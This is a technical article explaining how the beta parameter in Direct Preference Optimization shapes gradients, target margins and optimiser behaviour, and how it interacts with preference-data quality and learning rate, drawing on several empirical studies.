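# The beta parameter in Direct Preference Optimization: how it interacts with preference-data quality, and where a fixed value falls short

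## How DPO learns from preference pairs and where beta enters

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Training on large quantities of text makes the answers fluent without making them helpful. DPO addresses this using pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

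Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they described as complex and often unstable. DPO keeps one important setting from RLHF, a positive number called beta (β), which sets how far the model may move from its starting point to fit the comparisons. Most training runs use a static beta, meaning the same value applies to every pair throughout training.

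### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). These comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who could not defend one exact score over another can often still say which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

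To get from such choices to something a computer can optimise, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

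Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, and this property makes DPO possible. The model is crude. Real raters get tired, differ in expertise and disagree about values, but the formula reduces all of this to one chance of picking the response with the lower reward, which falls smoothly as the difference grows.

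In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

### From a priced objective to the DPO loss

A language model trained only to maximise a learned reward tends to end up producing strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text that raters compared. RLHF therefore charges for movement away from a reference model. This is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training, usually after a round of fine-tuning on example answers. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the objective for each prompt is

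$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the model being trained and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Beta sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

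This problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward, and beta sets the steepness of the tilt. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0. At a beta of 10 the better response rises from 50% to 52.5%. At a beta of 1 it reaches 73%, and at 0.1 it reaches 99.995%.

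Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got around the obstacle by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for the chosen and the rejected response, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. It cancels. Every remaining quantity is a probability that one of the two models can report for a given text. The last step is to substitute the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, for the ideal one, insert the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and take the negative logarithm of the resulting probability. That yields the DPO loss for one pair, the number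 that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the log-probability of the chosen response under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response. The quantity $h$ is the log-ratio margin. It measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

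### One pair in numbers

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so even a short answer has a large negative value. Suppose a pair looks like this partway through training:

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −38 | −39 | −1 |

The log-ratio margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. The trained model still gives the rejected response about 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one, but this ratio was about 55 under the reference model, and $h$ measures the change between the two models.

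Multiplying $h$ by beta gives the implicit reward margin, $M = \beta h$, which is the reward difference that the DPO model assigns to the pair. With a beta of 0.1, $M$ is 0.3, the model's implied probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is 57%, and the loss is 0.55. With a beta of 0.5, the same two sets of log-probabilities give an $M$ of 1.5, an implied probability of 82% and a loss of 0.20. The language model is equally far from its reference in both cases, so the results differ only because of how beta converts $h$ into a probability.

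An explicit reward margin comes from outside the model being trained. If a separately trained reward model scores the chosen response at 1.8 and the rejected one at 0.6, the explicit margin is 1.2. This can't be meaningfully compared with the implicit margin of 0.3, because the two are on different scales. The explicit margin also stays fixed as long as the reward model does, whereas the implicit margin is zero for every pair at the first step, when the trained model and the reference are identical, and reflects information about the pairs only as training proceeds. This difference matters for any scheme that uses $M$ to judge how useful a pair is.

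### A price and an inverse temperature

Beta starts as the weight on KL divergence and ends up as a multiplier inside a logistic function. Zhao lists these as two roles of one parameter. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the multiplier as the inverse temperature of a binary classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes. A low inverse temperature keeps the predicted probabilities near 50% over a wide range of margins, while a high one produces near-certain predictions from modest margins. Rafailov and colleagues combine both roles in a comment in the code they published with the method, where they describe beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty".

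A short calculation connects the two roles. Suppose raters would prefer the chosen response 90% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.9$, which requires $\beta h$ to be about 2.2. At a beta of 0.5 this takes a log-ratio margin of 4.4, and at a beta of 0.1 it takes 22. The smaller beta thus calls for five times the movement to express the same preference, just as a lower price of divergence would suggest. (A margin of 22 means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 3.5 billion. Spread over two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a change of roughly 0.055 in log-probability per token.)

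The calculation assumes many ratings of the same pair, but in real data each pair usually has one label. With one label, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, however large $h$ already is. The formula contains no separate KL term to stop that growth, as Kruzhilov (2026) emphasizes in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. How far the model moves from the reference model depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on beta. In Kruzhilov's experiments at a fixed learning rate, this distance first rose and then fell as beta increased, because beta also scales the size of each update.

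This helps explain why published descriptions of beta contradict one another. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, associate low values with aggressive updates and high values with conservative ones. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the opposite, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller values keeping the model closer to the reference. Both papers use the same loss. Wu and colleagues' description fits where training would end if it ran to its optimum, while *SP^2DPO*'s fits the strength of a single step early in training.

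In Kruzhilov's analysis, the beta in the DPO loss equals $\lambda / s_a$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on divergence from the reference model and $s_a$ is the scale of the noise in raters' judgments. The standard derivation sets $s_a$ to 1. Preference data alone cannot separate the two quantities, so the same beta may reflect a strong penalty with noisy raters or a weak penalty with more consistent ones.

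### The usual default, and the data it meets

Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and reported that they had not meaningfully tuned it. Wu and colleagues describe 0.1 as the typical setting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends starting there and tuning between 0.05 and 0.5.

Most of the preference pairs in this line of research come from three datasets. Anthropic HH contains about 170,000 dialogues between people and an automated assistant, each ending in two responses with a human label for the more helpful or less harmful one. Reddit TL;DR contains Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries of them. UltraFeedback uses scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human ratings. GPT-4 scored responses from four language models, and researchers pair higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones.

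Researchers mostly report results as win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a comparison answer. On Anthropic HH, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the dataset's chosen response, so a 50% win rate means parity with the chosen responses. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of open-ended instructions in which a language-model judge compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. It has a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Win rates from different judges are not directly comparable. Kruzhilov, for instance, ran AlpacaEval 2 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge.

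The pairs in these datasets vary widely in how close the two responses are in quality. The difference is small in a low-gap pair and large in a high-gap pair. Wu and colleagues used Anthropic HH unmodified as a low-gap dataset. To make a high-gap version, they kept the chosen responses and replaced each rejected one with the output of a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. They also equate a low gap with high data quality because they consider close comparisons more informative, but that is a hypothesis about training and should not be built into the definition. Zhao notes that rejected responses that are all obviously bad may teach the model only coarse distinctions, but also that labels become noisy when the two responses are too similar.

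Such noise can move the best beta far from the default. In an experiment in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model produced unreliable preference pairs by judging its own answers. DPO with a beta of 0.1 then solved 5.06% of test problems at the first attempt. The best configuration, with a beta of 5, solved 13.56%, although ordinary fine-tuning did better. The learning rate and number of passes through the data may account for some of the difference. Even so, a beta of 5 is ten times the top of the range in the practitioners' guide. It also contradicts a naive reading of Kruzhilov's formula, in which noisier raters imply a smaller beta if the penalty for divergence stays fixed. A plausible reason is that the formula assumes enough comparisons to recover the true preference frequencies. When each pair has only one doubtful label, a larger beta lets the model fit that label with a smaller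 change, whether or not the label is correct.

If different kinds of data call for different values of beta, a single value may not suit a dataset that mixes them. *SP^2DPO* argues that a global beta implicitly treats a critical safety violation and a minor preference of style as equally informative. Lee and colleagues argue from optimisation theory that the KL penalty stands in for a limit on how far the model may stray from the reference, and they see no reason why one limit should suit every pair. The objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so every step of the derivation above would still hold if beta varied by prompt. The derivation would generally not hold if beta varied between pairs sharing a prompt, since the implied rewards could then contradict one another.

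Since 2024, several groups have argued that one beta does not suit pairs of very different quality, and have proposed recomputing it for each batch of training data or for each pair. A fair test compares these schemes with a fixed beta tuned to the dataset, which is harder to beat than an untuned default of 0.1.

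## What beta does to a single training update

DPO trains a model in many small steps. At each step, an optimiser takes a batch of preference pairs and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The optimiser then moves the model's parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Beta affects how strongly each pair contributes to that movement and how large the pair's log-ratio margin $h$ must become before the contribution fades.

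### Scale and saturation

The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(t)$ is $-\sigma(-t)$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The minus sign means that raising $h$ lowers the loss. The size of the derivative, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, determines how strongly the pair's update favours a larger margin. The full gradient is the derivative times the gradient of $h$ with respect to the parameters, which points in the direction that makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Beta doesn't appear in the gradient of $h$.

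*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts of the pull "scale" and "saturation". The scale is beta itself. The saturation factor, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. It is one half at the start of training, falls towards zero as the model comes to agree with the label, and rises towards one if it comes to disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues) reports that training without this factor can make the model degenerate, so the factor matters even when beta is fixed.

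A change in beta moves the two factors in opposite directions whenever $h$ is positive:

| Log-ratio margin $h$ | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.062 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the first step, a beta of 0.5 pulls five times as hard as a beta of 0.1. The two pull about equally near $h = 5$, and by $h = 20$ the higher beta pulls about 1/500 as hard as the lower one. If $h$ rose at a rate proportional to the pull, the higher beta would bring the pair to a margin of 5 in about half the time the lower one needs, but would take about 100 times as long to reach 20.

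Saturation also affects which pairs contribute most to an update. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves, for a family of losses that includes DPO, that a pair's pull becomes exponentially small once its margin is far above $1/\beta$, so pairs with smaller margins dominate the sum. This threshold is 10 for a beta of 0.1 and 2 for a beta of 0.5. In a batch where nine pairs have reached a margin of 10 and one is still at zero, the pair at zero supplies 17% of the total pull with a beta of 0.1 and 89% with a beta of 0.5. A higher beta therefore concentrates training on what the model hasn't yet learned, which may be a subtle distinction or a wrong label.

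### When a higher beta pulls harder

The table compares two widely separated values. For a small increase in beta, the sign of the effect follows from differentiating the pull with respect to beta while holding $h$ fixed:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big] = \sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[1 - \beta h\,\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. With $u = \beta h$, the bracket is zero when $u\,\sigma(u) = 1$, or equivalently $u = 1 + e^{-u}$, which gives $u \approx 1.28$. Raising beta strengthens the pull when $u$ is below this value and weakens it when $u$ is above. An implicit reward margin of 1.28 corresponds to a predicted probability of 78% for the chosen response, so the effect reverses well before the model is certain. The reversal occurs at $h = 12.8$ for a beta of 0.1 and at $h = 2.6$ for a beta of 0.5.

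These thresholds are consistent with the crossing near $h = 5$ in the table. At that margin, the pull peaks at 0.056 when beta is about 0.26. Betas of 0.1 and 0.5 lie on opposite sides of that peak and produce about the same weaker pull.

If $h$ is negative, $u\,\sigma(u)$ is also negative and the bracket exceeds one, so a higher beta always strengthens the pull. A negative margin means training has so far moved the model against the label, relative to the reference model. This can happen by accident early in training, because other pairs push the model the opposite way, or because the label is wrong. As $h$ falls, the pull on such a pair approaches beta, so beta caps the influence that any single pair can have through its margin. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same two effects, faster decay at large positive gaps and stronger updates at negative ones, for a related loss that averages log-probabilities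 over tokens and uses no reference model.

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, argues that a low beta produces "gradient laziness" on pairs the model is uncertain about, because the pull there is only about half of beta, which agrees with the formula. Chai also claims that a high beta amplifies all gradients, but this holds only below the threshold. Above it, a higher beta weakens the gradients on pairs the model has already learned. Because raising beta can increase the pull early in training and reduce it later, the formula alone doesn't settle whether hard pairs need a higher or a lower value.

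### The target margin

So far each pair has pulled in one direction only. Suppose instead that many raters judge the same pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefer response A to response B. The average loss then contains both labels, and its derivative with respect to the margin in favour of A is

$$-\beta\big[p\,\sigma(-\beta h) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\beta h)\big] = -\beta\big[p - \sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

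The majority pulls the margin up and the minority pulls it down. They balance when $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, the condition applied earlier to 90% agreement. Solving it for any share gives the target margin:

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

The logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ is the log-odds of the preference, or logit. It depends only on the raters, and beta converts it into a distance that the model must travel:

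| Share preferring A | Log-odds | Target $h^*$ at β = 0.1 | Target $h^*$ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |

Beta divides every target by the same number, so it changes the overall distance but not the proportions between pairs. A low-gap pair on which raters split 60 to 40 has a modest target at either setting.

The formula assumes that each pair can reach its own target. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when this holds. The log-odds minimise the loss if the model can assign any number to any pair, but DPO can assign only differences between the scores of individual responses, and these differences must add up. If 90% of raters prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model has to predict that 98.8% prefer A to C. If only 90% do, no model can meet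 all three targets, even though the raters' ordering is consistent. A shared beta cannot fix this, because it scales all three margins together.

### Labels that nothing contradicts

The log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 100%, so a pair that always receives the same label has an infinite target margin, even when the log-odds are divided by a larger beta.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this as a basic weakness of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). At the optimum of the loss, the rejected response has zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. The problem can arise even when the wider population disagrees, because a small sample of raters may still be unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer A, three raters chosen at random will all pick A about half the time. With the usual single label per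 pair, the observed share preferring A is always 0% or 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three possible responses and one comparison per pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated the run with ten random seeds. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO converged on always giving A. They suggest that RLHF may suffer less because its separate reward model would need infinite scores to fit such labels, and in practice developers regularise that model, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect.

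A real DPO run never reaches an infinite margin either. Updates to one pair also move the others, because all pairs share the model's parameters, and the pull on any single pair fades as its margin grows. Kruzhilov models the end of training by assuming that a pair stops moving once its pull drops below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise in the gradients, a falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) = \tau$ gives the margin at which the pair stops:

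$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the pull is below the tolerance from the first step and the model never leaves its starting point. Above $2\tau$, the final margin rises with beta until beta is about $4.6\tau$, then declines. At the peak, $\beta h$ is again about 1.28, because at that value a small change in beta barely changes the pull and so barely moves the stopping point.

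Kruzhilov tested this model by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The training used a fixed learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters in direct proportion to the gradient. The margin peaked at a beta near 0.003. In a related comparison, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The usual range of beta is well above this peak, where a higher beta does keep the model closer to its reference.

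These effects are hard to detect from the training loss, because it depends on beta and $h$ only through their product. Kruzhilov also compared two runs on UltraFeedback, one with twice the beta and half the learning rate of the other. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three. Picking the beta with the lowest loss is therefore not a sound way to tune it.

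### IPO's fixed target

To make the penalty effective again, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. In the notation used here, the loss for one labelled pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's target margin is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at a beta of 0.1 and 1 at a beta of 0.5. Once a pair passes its target, the gradient reverses and reduces the margin, whereas DPO keeps increasing the margin of a pair with one label indefinitely. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and raters always prefer the first, DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100% at any beta. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% at a beta of 0.1, 73% at 0.5 and 51% at 10. If some labels contradict the majority, IPO's target shrinks in proportion to the majority's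 lead, to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, where $p$ is the share of labels that agree with the majority. At a beta of 0.1 and 90% agreement, the target is 4, compared with 22 for DPO.

IPO's drawback, as Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, is that it aims for an implicit reward margin of one half on every pair, which strengthens the signal where the true difference is smaller than that and dampens it where the difference is larger. A margin of one half corresponds to a preference probability of 62%. If each pair has one label, an obvious factual error therefore gets the same target as a slight awkwardness of style, and adjusting a static beta moves both targets together. The original evidence for IPO also comes only from toy problems with at most four responses, and its inventors left language models to future work.

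Beta also affects IPO's updates differently. With the loss as written above, the gradient at $h = 0$ has size $1/\beta$, as Kruzhilov notes, so a lower beta makes the first step larger, not smaller as in DPO. (The algorithm in the original IPO paper multiplies the loss by the penalty strength, which makes the first gradient 1 at every setting.) A beta that works well in DPO is therefore little help in choosing one for IPO.

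### Why a per-pair beta is not a loss weight

A developer who wants some pairs to count for more can multiply their losses by larger weights. Giving those pairs a larger beta does the same thing at the first training step. Every margin is zero at that point, so raising one pair's beta from 0.1 to 0.5 has the same effect on the gradient as multiplying its loss by 5.

The equivalence breaks as soon as the margin moves. To imitate a pair with its own beta $\beta_i$ by weighting a loss that uses a common beta $\bar\beta$, the weight would have to be

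$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i h)}{\bar\beta\,\sigma(-\bar\beta h)}$$

For a $\beta_i$ of 0.5 and a $\bar\beta$ of 0.1, this comes to 7.4 at a margin of −5, 5 at zero, 1 at a margin of 5 and 0.002 at 20, so no constant weight can match it at every margin. A fixed weight of 5 would match the first step, where the margin is zero, but at a margin of 20 it would still scale the update by 0.06, while the pair's own beta would scale it by almost zero.

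This is the idea behind a proposition of He and colleagues. They assume that at least three pairs have distinct nonzero margins over a range of parameter settings, and conclude that no set of fixed weights with a single beta can reproduce the gradients of a set of differing betas. To prove this, they match the coefficient on each pair's gradient and observe that the required weight depends on $h$. This step also needs the assumption that the gradients of different pairs are linearly independent. In addition, a fixed weight fails more because one pair's margin moves through several values than because there are three different pairs. Three is still the right number of values, because the required weight rises and then falls as $h$ increases, so a constant can match it at two margins but not at three.

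Changing beta moves a contested pair's target margin, but multiplying the pair's average loss by a weight does not. The weight scales both opposing pulls equally, so they still balance at $\operatorname{logit}(p)/\bar\beta$. It changes how fast the pair reaches that margin and how strongly it competes with other pairs. If the weight depends on which response the rater chose, however, the two pulls change by different amounts and the target moves. Rho uses weights of this kind to shift the targets without changing beta.

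Setting beta separately for each pair can therefore work against its purpose. He et al. assign values between 0.03 and 0.3, with the highest going to the pairs they most want the model to learn from. A pair with a beta of 0.3 starts with ten times the pull of a pair at 0.03. Beyond a margin of about 10, it pulls more weakly than the pair at 0.03. If it has a finite target margin, that target is one-tenth of what it would be for the same preference at 0.03.

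### What Adam cancels

The discussion above describes the gradient, but most DPO runs use Adam or its variant AdamW to turn the gradient into an update. These optimisers keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divide the first average by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by five therefore multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by five, which leaves the step unchanged.

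Kruzhilov works out how this applies to beta. Under plain SGD the scale factor is clearly visible. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the first gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. For Adam, let $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ be the two running averages computed with the factor of beta taken out of the gradients. The update with learning rate $\eta$ is then

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

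where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Unless beta is extremely small, the last term is negligible and the scale factor disappears. Kruzhilov estimates that values between 0.01 and 0.2 exceed the point of failure by many orders of magnitude. The cancellation did fail in a run with a beta of $10^{-5}$, where the constant roughly halved the first updates and the loss initially stayed at its starting value.

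With Adam, then, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 does not make a run's first steps five times as large. Changing beta for all pairs affects the updates mainly through the saturation factor. In the batch of ten pairs described earlier, the lagging pair still supplies 17% of the pull at the lower beta and 89% at the higher one, because Adam rescales the combined gradient rather than each pair's contribution. Adam also partly offsets the shrinking of the gradient when all pairs saturate together, so a high beta may stop a run less abruptly than the table of pulls suggests.

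Adam also preserves differences in beta between pairs in the same batch, for the same reason. If two pairs are both at $h = 0$ and have betas of 0.1 and 0.5, the second contributes five times as much pull as the first, and Adam keeps that ratio. When beta changes from batch to batch, Adam partly cancels the effect. Its averages extend over many batches, so a sudden rise in beta still gives that batch extra influence, but the effect of a slow drift over training largely cancels.

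Dividing each pair's loss by its own beta would remove the scale factor for pairs too. Kruzhilov proposes this division for a shared beta, which leaves a pull of $\sigma(-\beta h)$ that starts at one half whatever beta is. With separate betas, a higher value would then weaken the pull at every positive margin, so the threshold of 1.28 would disappear. Each contested pair would keep its target margin. Methods that vary beta within a batch without this division change both the pairs' relative influence and their target margins, so either change could explain a gain in win rate.

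## How much DPO's results change with beta

To measure how much a finished model's quality depends on beta, researchers train the same model on the same pairs several times, with a different beta each time. In some experiments the model's score barely changes, while in others the model starts to produce gibberish. Much of this variation comes from differences in the learning rate, the base model and the range of betas tried.

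### A joint sweep of beta and learning rate

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran the broadest of these tests. They compared DPO with seven related losses and tuned beta and the learning rate together for each. For DPO on summarisation and chat, they tried betas of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The learning rates were 3, 5, 7 and 10 × 10⁻⁷, though they skipped the lowest for the Llama models because quality was already falling steadily as the rate came down. That makes 18 DPO runs for each Llama setting and 24 for Mistral. For mathematics they replaced 0.003 with 0.2. Each run started from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. These were the best DPO settings:

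| Model | Preference pairs | Best β | Best learning rate | Learning rate ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit TL;DR | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Worked maths solutions | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
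| Qwen 2.5 14B | Worked maths solutions | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The best beta varies by a factor of 33 across the six settings, and the usual default of 0.1 is best in only one of them. In the three UltraFeedback settings, the best value is 10 to 33 times lower than the default and falls below the 0.05 to 0.5 search range recommended in practitioners' guidance.

These values are less precise than they look, because several combinations of beta and learning rate were effectively tied. For the 8B Llama model, the best DPO run had a length-controlled win rate of 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 10.3% before preference training. The three best runs averaged 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is about the standard error of a single score.

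Response length may explain part of the difference between tasks. The log-ratio margin $h$ is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token produces a larger $h$ in a long chat answer than in a short summary, and a lower beta compensates for this. SimPO and ORPO, two of the other losses in the comparison, average log-probabilities over tokens, and their best betas differed much less between the two tasks than DPO's did. SimPO's best beta was 0.5 for summaries and 1 to 2 for chat, while ORPO's was 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 to 0.7 for chat. But length doesn't explain the mathematics results. Worked solutions are also long, yet DPO's best beta was high there, and the best values for SimPO and ORPO moved in opposite directions.

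The sweep also confirms that a good beta for DPO is a poor guide to choosing one for IPO, the squared-error variant. In all six settings, IPO's best beta was between one-tenth and one-half of DPO's.

### Over-optimisation and breakdown

A lower beta lets the model move further from its reference. At first this improves the answers, because the model can adjust more to the preferences. Beyond some point the answers get worse, even though the model fits the preferences more closely. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it also occurs in RLHF. RLHF's learned reward and DPO's implicit reward are both least reliable for text unlike their training data.

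Gorbatovski and colleagues measured this trade-off by estimating each model's KL divergence from its reference. For each beta, they kept the learning rate that gave the best quality, then plotted quality against divergence. The best runs form a Pareto front, where no other run has both higher quality and lower divergence. At high betas, DPO keeps the model close to its reference, with near-zero divergence. In all six settings, the best beta was above the lowest value tried, so lowering beta further stopped helping at some point.

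*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) mostly studies which preference pairs to train on and generally uses a beta of 0.1. When beta was lowered to 0.01 for two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by more than 10 points. Both models still answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. The runs made two passes over 6,000 pairs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

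The log-probabilities from the Mistral run show how this happened. The average for chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and the average for rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Because the rejected responses had dropped four times as far, the loss was very low even though the chosen responses had become far less probable. The lost probability had to go to other text, and the preference pairs contain no information about which other text is good.

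These averages correspond to a log-ratio margin of about 3,000. At a beta of 0.01, the implicit reward margin is 30 and the loss for such a pair is about 10⁻¹³, so the training loss would look excellent. The log-ratio margin is also 30 times $1/\beta$, the threshold beyond which a pair's own gradient fades, so saturation clearly did not stop the model from changing. The margins could have kept growing because updates for one pair also change the margins of others, and because Adam enlarges small gradients.

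Deng and colleagues found that they could avoid the breakdown without changing beta, either by lowering the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ or by stopping after the first pass. Both changes reduced the fall in log-probabilities.

A beta of 0.01 is not harmful in itself, since Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best 8B Llama model with less than a third of that beta and twice the learning rate Deng and colleagues used. But Gorbatovski and colleagues started from a base model with basic fine-tuning rather than a finished chat model, and made one pass over about 61,000 pairs instead of two passes over a selected 6,000. Any of these differences could have affected the results. The two studies agree that Mistral models are easier to over-optimize. Deng and colleagues saw a larger drop in log-probability for Mistral than for Llama, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' Mistral model did best at the lowest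 learning rate they tried.

### Why a sweep at one learning rate can mislead

Raising beta and lowering the learning rate can both keep a model closer to its reference. With Adam, the learning rate largely determines how fast the margins grow early in training, while beta mainly determines how large they must become before the gradient shrinks. If training ends before the margins get that large, beta has little effect.

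How much beta changes the results can depend on the learning rate. Suppose a low learning rate would bring a typical pair to a margin of 10 by the end of a run. The saturation factor, which starts at 0.5, would then be 0.48 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.38 at a beta of 0.05. The two runs would end in similar places, and a researcher might conclude that beta hardly matters. At ten times the learning rate, the same pair might be heading for a margin of 100, where the factor would be 0.27 at the lower beta but only 0.007 at the higher one. The run with the higher beta would slow down long before reaching that margin, so the two betas would produce quite different models.

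Changing the learning rate only partly substitutes for changing beta. When Kruzhilov doubled beta and halved the learning rate, the losses matched but the KL divergences did not. Equal losses imply similar values of $\beta h$, where $h$ is the margin, so the margin must be about twice as large in the run with half the beta.

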